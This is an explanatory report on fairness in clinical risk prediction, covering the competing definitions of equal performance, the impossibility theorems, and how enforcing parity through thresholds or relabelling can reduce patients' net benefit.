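# When equalizing model performance across patient groups conflicts with other clinical goods

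## What does equal performance across groups mean in clinical prediction?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of some outcome. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to a 58-year-old woman who has never had heart disease. The doctor enters her age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts into PREVENT-ASCVD, the set of equations that American cardiologists now use for this purpose. Her risk score is 6%, which means she has an estimated 6% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

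Doctors compare the score with a decision threshold and treat patients who score at or above it. For statins, the current thresholds come from the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarizes them. Doctors should start treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, so this woman gets a statin. Between 3% and 5%, a statin is reasonable after doctor and patient discuss it, and below 3% most patients get lifestyle advice. The 3% threshold is based on trials in people without earlier disease, in which the benefit of statins outweighed the potential harm at or above that event rate, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). Where such thresholds are set affects many people. Nearly 25 million more American adults qualify for a statin under the new guideline than under the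 old one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026).

If the equations overestimate risk by two percentage points for women like her, her real risk is 4%, and she should have been offered a discussion instead of a firm recommendation. Errors like this often affect some groups more than others. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes SCORE2, a European heart-risk score that underperforms in the Netherlands for poorer people and for people of non-Dutch origin. It also describes an American diabetes score that overestimated risk for non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it for non-Hispanic Black people. The natural response is to ask that a model perform equally well for everyone, which requires choosing among several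 exact meanings of "equally".

### Counting right and wrong predictions

All the usual measures can be calculated from one small table. This one follows a 100-patient example in *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020).

| | Have the outcome | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has, or will have, the outcome (20 of 100, or 20%). Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share of those patients whom it misses (4 of 20, or 20%). The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags (16 of 80, or 20%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome (16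 of 32, or 50%). Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly (80 of 100, or 80%).

Calibration measures how closely a model's scores match the observed rates of the outcome. If the model gave each flagged patient a score of 50% and everyone else a score of 6%, it would be well calibrated, because the outcome occurred in 16 of the 32 flagged patients (50%) and 4 of the other 68 (about 6%). If it gave the flagged patients a score of 80% instead, it would rank patients in the same order but overstate the risk for those it flagged.

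A threshold also sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. In a decision that doctor and patient share, the threshold should be the risk at which the expected harms of acting equal the expected benefits, as Coots, Linn and colleagues point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. If that risk is 20%, a one-in-five chance that treatment is needed balances a four-in-five chance that it is needless, so a needless treatment does a quarter as much harm as a needed one does good. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives, where the weight is *t*/(1 − *t*) for a threshold *t*. In the table, it is 16 − 16/4, or 12 per 100 patients.

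### Five meanings of "equal"

A group fairness criterion requires one of these quantities to be equal across groups. In the notation used here, Y = 1 means the patient has the outcome, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the patient, S is the score, and G is the patient's group, either *a* or *b*.

| Criterion | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal shares of each group flagged | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=b) |
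| Equal opportunity | Equal sensitivity | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=1, G=b) |
| Equalized odds | Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates | P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, G=b), for y = 0 and y = 1 |
| Predictive parity | Equal positive predictive value | P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 ∣ Ŷ=1, G=b) |
| Calibration within groups | A score of 20% means 20% in every group | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, G=g) = s, for every s and g |

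Lung cancer screening illustrates demographic parity and equal opportunity. Coots and colleagues applied a standard risk tool to data from a large American screening trial, using a 2% risk threshold for everyone. The tool flagged 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants, far from demographic parity. It also failed equal opportunity, because among participants who had lung cancer, it flagged 90% of Black, 87% of White, 72% of Asian and 56% of Hispanic patients.

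Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, with lending in mind. In lending, Y = 1 is a good outcome, repayment, and equal opportunity gives borrowers who would repay the same chance of a loan across groups. In medicine, Y = 1 is usually a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and being flagged gives a patient the opportunity for treatment. Equal opportunity then gives people who would otherwise have a heart attack the same chance of being offered preventive treatment, whichever group they belong to.

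*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version of calibration, which requires only that a given score carry the same probability of the outcome in both groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, the one in the table, which also requires that probability to equal the score. A score that reported double each patient's true risk could meet only the looser version. Kleinberg and colleagues also restate equalized odds as two conditions on scores that need no threshold. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it.

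Papers use different names for the same fairness criteria, and sometimes the same name for different criteria. Chouldechova's "error rate balance" is equalized odds, and her "statistical parity" is demographic parity. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, define equalized odds as "same AUROC", but the two are different. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it, over all possible thresholds. Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different error rates at the threshold doctors use. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, simulated this with a model constructed to be correct for both groups. The AUROC was 0.68 in each group. At a 10% threshold,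 sensitivity was 42% in the group with a base rate of 7.1% and 78% in the group with a base rate of 13.0%. The positive predictive values also differed, at 14% and 18%, so even perfect calibration does not guarantee predictive parity.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) notes that many of these criteria conflict with one another mathematically. Anyone who asks for equal performance therefore has to say which kind. Equality in any of these statistics also does not guarantee equal health. Hoche and colleagues distinguish model fairness, which is similar performance across groups, from outcome fairness, which concerns what happens to the patients afterwards. A model can perform similarly across groups and still lead to unequal outcomes if doctors ignore its warnings or trust them too much.

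### Why base rates differ, and what race stands for

Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type "oblivious" because checking them requires only the predictions, the outcomes and the group labels. The criteria therefore don't take into account why base rates differ between groups, and the reasons can vary widely.

Some of the difference comes from people's circumstances. Coots and colleagues report that Black men in the United States have the highest rates of lung cancer of any group of men, which researchers attribute partly to carcinogen exposure and access to healthcare. Black and Hispanic women less often succeed in giving birth vaginally after an earlier caesarean, and Coots and colleagues think income, education and access to care likely explain part of the gap. Biology also contributes in some cases, though seldom along racial lines. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and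 Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) explains that sickle cell trait protects against malaria, and that its distribution follows malaria across many countries and peoples.

The rest of the difference may come from the records. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, paired Black and White emergency patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and urgency score. At two American teaching hospitals, White patients were more likely to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points, and a blood culture, by just under one point. Black patients were about two points more likely to get a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The differences were small, and the study could not establish why doctors ordered the tests they did. They matter because developers often label untested patients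 as healthy when they train a model. An infection is then recorded as absent if nobody ordered a culture, and the group with fewer cultures appears to be at lower risk than it is. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* also found less testing of Black patients among those sent home from emergency departments, but no such gap among patients admitted to hospital.

This is a case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the outcome that matters, and is worse for some groups than others. Ladin and colleagues warn that the usual performance statistics cannot detect it, because they are calculated as if the recorded outcome were correct. A real difference in risk and a difference in testing look identical in the dataset, so telling them apart requires knowing how the data were produced.

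Race, which appears in most of the examples so far, is a social category. The National Academies committee found no genetic basis for it. Human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps across racial groups, and one label covers people with very diverse ancestry. Race does track how a society has treated people. In a dataset, it therefore serves as a proxy for factors that are missing or poorly measured, which Ladin and colleagues say include socioeconomic, environmental, cultural and genetic ones. A proxy can improve a prediction without causing the outcome, because prediction needs only a stable correlation. Race is also a crude proxy, since it assigns one average to everyone in the same category.

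### What equality can compete with

A hospital that equalizes one of these measures will usually have to change the model, the threshold or the data, and each of those changes can cost patients something else that medicine values. The goods at stake are these:

- Accuracy: correcting an intensive-care alarm for a very small group of patients can make it worse over the whole ward.
- Calibration: a man who is weighing up a prostate biopsy needs a risk figure that matches the cancer rate among men like him.
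- Benefit to each patient: a smoker whose risk lies above the screening threshold can expect to gain from a lung scan, whatever the totals for his group.
- Avoidance of needless treatment: a false alarm on that scan can lead to an invasive biopsy, with pain and complications.
- Good use of scarce resources: in 2021 the average wait for a deceased donor's kidney in the United States was five years, and more than half of listed candidates could expect to die or leave the list first.
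- Patient choice: a woman deciding between labour and a second caesarean can weigh the two properly only if the estimated chance of success is honest.
- Trust: equalizing often requires the patient's race as an input, and Ladin and colleagues fear that this may undermine confidence in the prediction and in medicine, though they know of no direct evidence that it does.

### Polar and non-polar decisions

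How much these goods conflict with equality depends on the kind of decision. Paulus and Kent call a decision polar when nearly everyone prefers the same result. A transplant list is the standard case. Every candidate could benefit from an organ, but there are too few, so each has an interest in ranking high, whether or not the ranking is accurate. If one patient moves up, another moves down. In other polar decisions, such as involuntary commitment or quarantine, everyone wants a low score.

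The statin prescription is non-polar because the 58-year-old woman and her doctor both want an accurate score, whether it is high or low. If the score is too high, she takes tablets for years that she didn't need, and if it is too low, she has a heart attack that she might have avoided. Prescribing her a statin also doesn't prevent any other patient from getting one.

Paulus and Kent conclude from this that group fairness criteria apply only to polar decisions, because questions of fairness arise when people make competing claims. For non-polar decisions, they require only that the model be unbiased, meaning that its design and data do not make it less valid for some groups. On this view, a difference in statin rates between two groups is not evidence of unfairness, but a difference in transplant rates might be.

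The line between polar and non-polar decisions is less firm than the two examples suggest. Ladin and colleagues, a panel that included both Paulus and Kent, accept that a non-polar decision can become polar when resources run short. A decision about a lung scan normally weighs the benefit and harm to one patient, but if a clinic has more smokers than appointments, patients compete for scans. The same estimate can also inform both kinds of decision. Doctors use estimated kidney function to refer patients for transplant and to set drug doses, so a patient may hope for a low estimate for the referral but need a correct one for dosing.

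## Why can no imperfect risk score satisfy every fairness measure?

The 100-patient table in the previous section has one column for patients with the outcome and one for patients without it. A group's base rate fixes the total of each column. Sensitivity then determines how many patients with the outcome are flagged, and the false positive rate determines how many patients without it are flagged. Those two counts determine the positive predictive value, so it can't be chosen separately. If two groups have different base rates but the same sensitivity and false positive rate, their positive predictive values must differ.

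### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no flag

Chouldechova wrote this relationship as a single equation. Take N patients with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. A model with true positive rate TPR correctly flags TPR × pN patients. If its positive predictive value is PPV, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. At a predictive value of 50% that is one false flag for each correct one, and at 25% it is three. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N patients without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

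FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The first factor, the odds of the outcome, depends on the group, and no change to the model can alter it. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the model raises no false alarms.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with base rates of 30% and 10%. A hospital could flag patients by a rule that equalizes sensitivity and positive predictive value (the equal-PPV rule), or by one that equalizes sensitivity and the false positive rate (the equalized-odds rule).

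| | Equal-PPV rule, A | Equal-PPV rule, B | Equalized-odds rule, A | Equalized-odds rule, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| False positives | 240 | 80 | 140 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 63.2% | 30.8% |
| False positive rate | 34.3% | 8.9% | 20% | 20% |
| Outcome rate among the unflagged | 11.5% | 2.4% | 9.7% | 2.7% |

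Under the equal-PPV rule, a healthy patient in group A is nearly four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy patient in group B. The equalized-odds rule removes that gap, but a flagged patient then has a 63% chance of disease in one group and a 31% chance in the other. A doctor who reads every flag the same way will misjudge the risk in both groups. The hospital could also hold PPV at 50% and the false positive rate at 8.9% in both groups, but sensitivity in group A would then drop to 21%, and the model would find 62 of the 300 group A patients with the disease.

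The conflict also arises when base rates are closer together. Paulus and Kent compare their 100-patient group, which has a base rate of 20%, with a group at 30%. If both groups have the same error rates, the positive predictive value rises from 50% in the first group to about 63% in the second. If the predictive values for flagged and unflagged patients are the same in both groups, the false positive rate rises from 20% to about 39%.

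The equation came out of a dispute about American courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that Black and White defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true, and that the first followed from the second. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates.

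### The theorem for risk scores

The conflict remains even when doctors use the risk score itself instead of a flag, which discards most of the score's information. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class all at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

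The proof takes two steps. The first starts with the patients in a group who have a score of 20%. Calibration means that 20% of them have the outcome, so the scores of all these patients add up to the number who have it. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to pN, the number of patients in the group who have the outcome.

Second, split that sum. Let y be the average score of patients with the outcome and x the average score of patients without it. Then pN × y + (1 − p)N × x = pN, which rearranges to:

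x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The odds of the outcome appear here, as in Chouldechova's equation. Each group's equation describes a straight line, and the two balance conditions require both groups to share the same point (x, y). For base rates of 30% and 10%, the lines are x = (3/7)(1 − y) and x = (1/9)(1 − y). They cross only at y = 1 and x = 0, where every patient with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. With an imperfect score, the groups must differ in x, y or both. For example, if patients with the outcome average 60% in both groups, patients without it must average 17% in group A and 4% in group B.

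The first exception is equal base rates. The two lines then coincide, and a score can satisfy all three conditions, but may not. Giving every patient the base rate as their score always satisfies them, but is useless for deciding whom to treat. The second exception is perfect prediction, which no tool for ten-year heart risk comes close to achieving.

The proof applies however the scores were produced, whether by a simple formula or a neural network, and with or without race as an input. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, in which one of the people who proved the theorem surveys responses to it, stresses that it also applies to human judgment. A cardiologist's estimates from experience are subject to the same constraint as an equation's, so switching off the software does not remove it.

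### Keeping calibration and one error rate

Many clinicians would give up balance before they gave up calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a developer who insists on calibration can keep only one constraint from equalized odds. The developer can equalize the average score of patients with the outcome, the average score of patients without it, or a single weighted sum of the two kinds of error. Adding a second, different constraint makes the requirements incompatible again.

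Equalizing even one measure can require making scores less informative for one group. Suppose both groups have calibrated scores, and patients with the outcome have average scores of 60% in group A and 50% in group B. If nobody knows how to improve either score, the averages can match only if group A's comes down. Pleiss and colleagues lower it by picking patients in group A at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 30%. The scores stay calibrated because 30% of patients picked at random do have the outcome. If the method picks one patient in three, the average for group A patients with the outcome falls to 50%, matching group B's.

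The other kind of error then becomes more unequal. Among patients without the outcome, the average risk score rises from 17% to 21% in group A and stays at 6% in group B. Group B gains nothing, and a randomly chosen third of group A's patients lose the benefit of their own test results. Pleiss and colleagues call their method unsatisfactory for this reason, but they also prove that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors.

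Sometimes a calibrated score cannot satisfy even one constraint. To equalize the averages for patients without the outcome, the developer would have to raise group B's from 6% to 17%. Giving everyone in group B the base rate, which is the least informative calibrated score, would raise it only to 10%. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem with the COMPAS data. They had less difficulty with a dataset of 906 adults, some with heart disease. They counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, and the scores for middle-aged and older people were already almost equal on that measure, so little had to change. The two age groups still faced different mixes of errors.

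### How much unfairness there is to share out

The theorem rules out perfect fairness without giving the size of the shortfall. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked that out. They assume only global calibration, which means that among all patients with a score of 20%, with both groups pooled, 20% have the outcome. For any such score and a yes-or-no outcome:

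weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × (A's share of patients with the outcome − A's share of patients without it)

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among patients with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap between their outcome rates among patients with the same score. The weights are larger where there are more patients and where the two groups are more evenly mixed. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between each patient's score and outcome (1 or 0). Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

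The proof uses covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Weighted miscalibration equals the covariance of outcome and group minus the covariance of score and group. Weighted imbalance equals the covariance of score and group minus the part of that covariance that the outcome accounts for. Adding the two cancels the covariance of score and group. So if accuracy stays the same, tying the score more or less closely to group membership raises one kind of unfairness by as much as it lowers the other.

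The two flagging rules in the table are an example of this. Each flags 640 of the 2,000 patients, and 320 of the flagged patients have the disease. Elzayn and Goldin turn a flag into a score by giving flagged patients their pooled outcome rate (50%) and unflagged patients theirs (5.9%). Both rules therefore have the same mean squared error, 0.1176. Group A contains 75% of the patients with the disease and 43.75% of those without it, a difference of 0.3125. The total is 0.1176 × 0.3125, or 0.0368, under either rule.

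| Contribution to the total | Equal-PPV rule | Equalized-odds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.0221 | 0 |
| Gap in positive predictive values | 0 | 0.0250 |
| Gap in outcome rates among the unflagged | 0.0147 | 0.0118 |
| Total | 0.0368 | 0.0368 |

Switching rules moves the unfairness from false alarms to the meaning of a flag without reducing the total unfairness. A better blood test would reduce the total, and one that halved the mean squared error would halve it under either rule. A fix that reduces accuracy increases the total. Randomly replacing scores in group A raises the mean squared error across both groups from 0.085 to 0.100 and the total unfairness from 0.0266 to 0.0313.

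Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on four standard datasets, covering reoffending, income, credit and bank marketing. As they gave their models more features, error and total unfairness both fell. Widely used fairness methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to reduce accuracy, so total unfairness grew. None of the data was medical, but the identity is algebraic and holds for any globally calibrated score.

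Accuracy and fairness can conflict under some definitions of fairness. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single model that has to serve two groups whose features predict the outcome differently. It defines fairness as equal average error in the two groups. Under that definition, a planner may have to accept worse predictions overall to bring the groups' average errors closer together. The identity concerns imbalance and miscalibration, so it does not apply to this definition.

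The total is also a net figure, because its positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose a score is too high for low-risk patients in group A and too low for high-risk patients in the same group. The two errors could cancel exactly, even though the score misleads patients at both ends. The weights also reduce how much small groups contribute to the total. Each weight includes the group's share of patients with the outcome multiplied by everyone else's share. That product is 0.25 for a group that makes up half of those patients, but 0.0099 for a group that makes up 1%. A hospital could therefore serve a very small group badly and still report a small total. Elzayn and Goldin say that the cancelling is a mathematical fact, not a moral defence.

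### Allowing a margin

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, object that hardly anyone needs exact equality. If a regulator would accept error rates that differ by a few percentage points between two groups, the theorem may not matter much in practice. They used a computer to count the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value that two groups could have. When they required exact equality, they found 3,640 combinations on their grid, all for groups with equal base rates. When they allowed a margin of ten points, they found 199,314. With a five-point margin, solutions existed for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases 20.

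This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. As the allowed margin shrinks to zero, so does the room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, but a margin of five points leaves a fair amount.

Whether that leeway is useful depends on the model. With predictive values near 50%, groups A and B would fit inside a five-point margin only if sensitivity fell from 80% to about 25%. A much better model would fit if it had 80% sensitivity in both groups, false positive rates of 6% in A and 1.5% in B, and predictive values of about 85% and 86%. Even then, a healthy patient in group A would be four times as likely to get a false alarm, because a margin in percentage points allows large relative differences when the rates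 are small, as they often are in screening.

Bell and colleagues also tested 32 combinations of outcome and personal characteristic from five real datasets, and only three had no solution. Solutions were harder to find when base rates were low. For example, a German-language exam in Ukraine, with an overall rate of 11% and an 18-point gap between urban and rural areas, had no solution, while a dataset on travel times, with an overall rate of 54% and a 21-point gap between racial groups, had many.

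Bell and colleagues' one medical dataset shows that a solution can exist and still be of little practical use. It covers 520 people in Bangladesh, of whom 90% of the women and 45% of the men had diabetes. The three measures could agree only if the model flagged between 5% and 10% of everyone. Since 62% of the people had diabetes, the model would miss at least five in six of them even if everyone it flagged had the disease. The search also used the true outcomes to choose whom to flag, so it showed only that a suitable set of people existed. Bell and colleagues leave open how a developer would find a model that could identify those people in advance.

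### Calibrating the score and equalizing the decision

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found another case that the theorem doesn't cover. Kleinberg and colleagues apply all three conditions to the score, and Chouldechova applies all of hers to the flag. A developer could instead require that the score be calibrated and that the decisions based on it have equal error rates.

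The equalized-odds rule in the table already does this. If flagged patients receive a score of 63.2% in group A and 30.8% in group B, and unflagged patients receive 9.7% and 2.7%, each score matches the outcome rate among the patients who receive it, so the scores are calibrated within groups. Treating everyone who scores 20% or more applies the same threshold to both groups and gives both a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

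Reich and Vijaykumar prove that the method works only if, in each group, flagged patients have an outcome rate at or above the threshold and unflagged patients have one below it. At a threshold of 50%, group B's flagged patients would go untreated and the error rates would no longer be equal. Better data widens the range of thresholds that work, because more accurate scores separate flagged from unflagged patients more sharply. With the COMPAS data, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not match even one error rate across groups on that data, but they compared average scores, while Reich and Vijaykumar compared only decisions at one threshold.

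The method has three drawbacks in clinical use. Predictive values still differ between groups, so the same flag corresponds to a different risk in each group. The method also has to shift some patients' scores at random to equalize error rates, so two patients with identical results can get different scores. And the equality holds only if everyone uses the intended threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the method to a range of thresholds, with some further loss of accuracy. The method therefore suits a transplant programme with one cut-off better than it suits statins, where doctors and patients may have good reasons to choose different thresholds.

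### Outcomes on a scale

Everything so far concerns outcomes that either happen or don't. Many clinical equations instead estimate a quantity, and the most important one for this report is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the standard measure of kidney function. GFR runs from near zero in kidney failure to above 100 in healthy young adults. Elzayn and Goldin show that the impossibility need not hold for quantities like this.

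Their counterexample can be restated in terms of kidney function. Suppose true GFR is spread evenly from 0 to 120, and a crude test gives a reading of 90 for every patient above 60 and 30 for every patient below. Group A makes up 90% of the patients above 60 and 10% of those below, with both groups spread evenly within each half. Among patients with a reading of 90, both groups have a true average of 90, and among those with a reading of 30, both have a true average of 30, so the test is calibrated within groups. It is also balanced, because two patients with the same true GFR always get the same reading regardless of group. The test therefore meets both requirements even though it is far from perfect and the groups have very different kidney function.

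For a yes-or-no outcome, a more accurate score always has a smaller total unfairness. But when the outcome is a quantity, a more accurate equation can have a larger total than a less accurate one, because the total depends on whether the errors are concentrated at the levels where one group is more common.

This exception probably doesn't apply to real kidney equations. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility returns when two conditions both hold. The first is that a group's share of patients rises or falls steadily with the outcome. The second is that predictions don't exaggerate differences, so two patients whose true values are 10 points apart get predictions at most 10 points apart on average. The crude test breaks the second condition because its reading jumps from 30 to 90 at the midpoint. Equations fitted by regression usually do the opposite and pull estimates toward the average.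 The yes-or-no theorems also apply whenever a doctor asks whether a patient's GFR is below the cut-off for a transplant referral.

### What the theorem leaves open

Unequal base rates make some gap unavoidable, but a developer can't use the theorem to excuse a particular gap, because label bias may account for part of it. Paulus and Kent argue that critics can't infer unfairness from a gap alone either, because if fair decisions are possible at all, fair and unfair decisions must both produce unequal results.

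The mathematics also doesn't settle which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. People tend to favour the measure that suits their own position. A doctor acting on a risk score wants it calibrated, while a healthy patient facing a needless biopsy has more reason to care about the false positive rate. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of computer science, philosophy and law, found no consensus on which measure should come first.

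## What happens to patients when a model is made to perform equally?

A model's false positive rate affects patients through the treatments they get or go without. One way to choose between conflicting fairness measures is to work out what each would do to patients' health. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, with UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections, as their example. A revision had brought UTICalc closer to equal opportunity across racial groups, but whether patients are better off also depends on how much a needed treatment helps and how much a needless one harms.

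### The best treatment threshold

In the statin decision, the patient either would or would not have a heart attack without a statin, and the doctor either prescribes one or doesn't. That makes four possible results, each with some value to the patient.

| | Would have a heart attack | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | u₁ | u₃ |
| Untreated | u₂ | u₄ |

For a patient whose risk is p, treatment is worth p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₃ on average, and no treatment is worth p × u₂ + (1 − p) × u₄. Treatment is the better choice when:

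p × (u₁ − u₂) > (1 − p) × (u₄ − u₃)

The first bracket is the benefit of treating a patient who needs treatment, and the second is the harm of treating one who doesn't. The two sides are equal when p = harm/(harm + benefit), which is the best threshold, *t*. This means the benefit is (1 − *t*)/*t* times the harm.

Before 2026, the American statin guideline used a risk threshold of 7.5%. Since 0.925/0.075 is 12.3, that threshold implies that treating one patient who needs a statin is worth treating about twelve who don't. The current 5% threshold implies a ratio of 19 to one.

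"Needed" here means only that the patient would have a heart attack or stroke without a statin, and statins often fail to prevent these events. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues assume that a statin lowers ten-year risk by 27.5%. At a risk of 7.5%, doctors would have to treat about 48 people to prevent one event. Setting the treatment threshold at 7.5% implies that preventing one event is only just worth treating that many people.

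The weight that net benefit puts on each false positive, *t*/(1 − *t*), is this harm divided by this benefit, so net benefit is measured in needed treatments. In terms of error rates:

Net benefit per patient = TPR × base rate − FPR × (1 − base rate) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

### Why one threshold suits every group

The derivation does not use the patient's group. If the score is calibrated within each group and the four values are the same for everyone, patients with a 10% risk gain the same from treatment in every group. The same threshold therefore maximizes net benefit in every group, as Pfohl and colleagues confirmed in a simulation.

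Error rates will usually still differ. Suppose groups C and D each have 1,000 patients, and a calibrated model sorts them into four risk levels.

| Risk score | Patients in C | With the outcome | Patients in D | With the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 350 | 14 | 350 | 14 |
| 6% | 100 | 6 | 350 | 21 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 250 | 25 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 70 |

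With a threshold of 7.5%, doctors treat everyone who scores 10% or 20%. Sensitivity is 80% in group C and 50% in group D, because a larger share of the heart attacks in group D happen to people whose risk was low. A fairness audit would find a 30-point gap in sensitivity, even though every patient got the best treatment decision for someone at that risk.

### How parity costs patients benefit

To close the gap, a hospital could lower group D's threshold to 5% or raise group C's to 15%. Either change gives both groups the same sensitivity.

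| | C: sensitivity | C: false positive rate | C: net benefit | D: sensitivity | D: false positive rate | D: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% for both | 80% | 52% | 41.9 | 50% | 28% | 13.5 |
| 5% for D | 80% | 52% | 41.9 | 80% | 64% | 7.8 |
| 15% for C | 50% | 22% | 33.8 | 50% | 28% | 13.5 |

Lowering the threshold for group D means treating 350 more people, each with a 6% risk. Of those, 21 need the treatment and 329 don't, which is almost 16 needless treatments for each needed one. At an exchange rate of twelve to one, the harm outweighs the benefit. All of the loss falls on group D, the group the hospital wanted to help, which loses 42% of its net benefit. Raising the threshold for group C withdraws treatment from 300 people with a 10% risk, 30 of whom need it, and does nothing for group D.

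Developers can also enforce parity while they train the model. Training normally searches for the formula with the smallest prediction error. A fairness penalty changes the target to:

prediction error + λ × (difference between groups)

The developer chooses λ, and a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. Pulling everyone's scores towards the average can shrink the gap, so a strong penalty tends to do this. The model then underestimates risk for high-risk patients and overestimates it for low-risk patients. A doctor who still treats at 7.5% is in effect using a different threshold without knowing it. The model may also get worse at ranking patients by risk, which changing the threshold can't fix.

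A third method keeps the model unchanged but switches the labels it gives some patients from "low risk" to "high risk" or the reverse.

### Levelling down in lung cancer screening

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) describe how changing labels can go wrong. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but underestimates Black patients' risk, so its sensitivity is lower for them than for White patients. It might flag 60% of the Black patients who will develop cancer and 80% of the White patients who will.

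The developer relabels some Black patients from low-risk to high-risk, starting with those the model was least confident were low-risk. More Black patients get follow-up, and doctors find more cancers. There are also more false alarms, but a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. The developer continues until further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. Suppose sensitivity for Black patients has reached 70% by then.

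A ten-point gap in sensitivity remains, and the developer can still close it by relabelling White patients from high-risk to low-risk until their sensitivity also falls to 70%. This is known as levelling down. Ten of every 100 White patients who will develop cancer would lose follow-up they would otherwise have had, and no Black patient would benefit.

The model had underestimated Black patients' risk, so relabelling them corrected an error and could raise their net benefit. But in group D above, the scores were already right, and treating more people made the group worse off. A gap in sensitivity does not distinguish the two cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such gaps as a useful warning that a system may be harming one group, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

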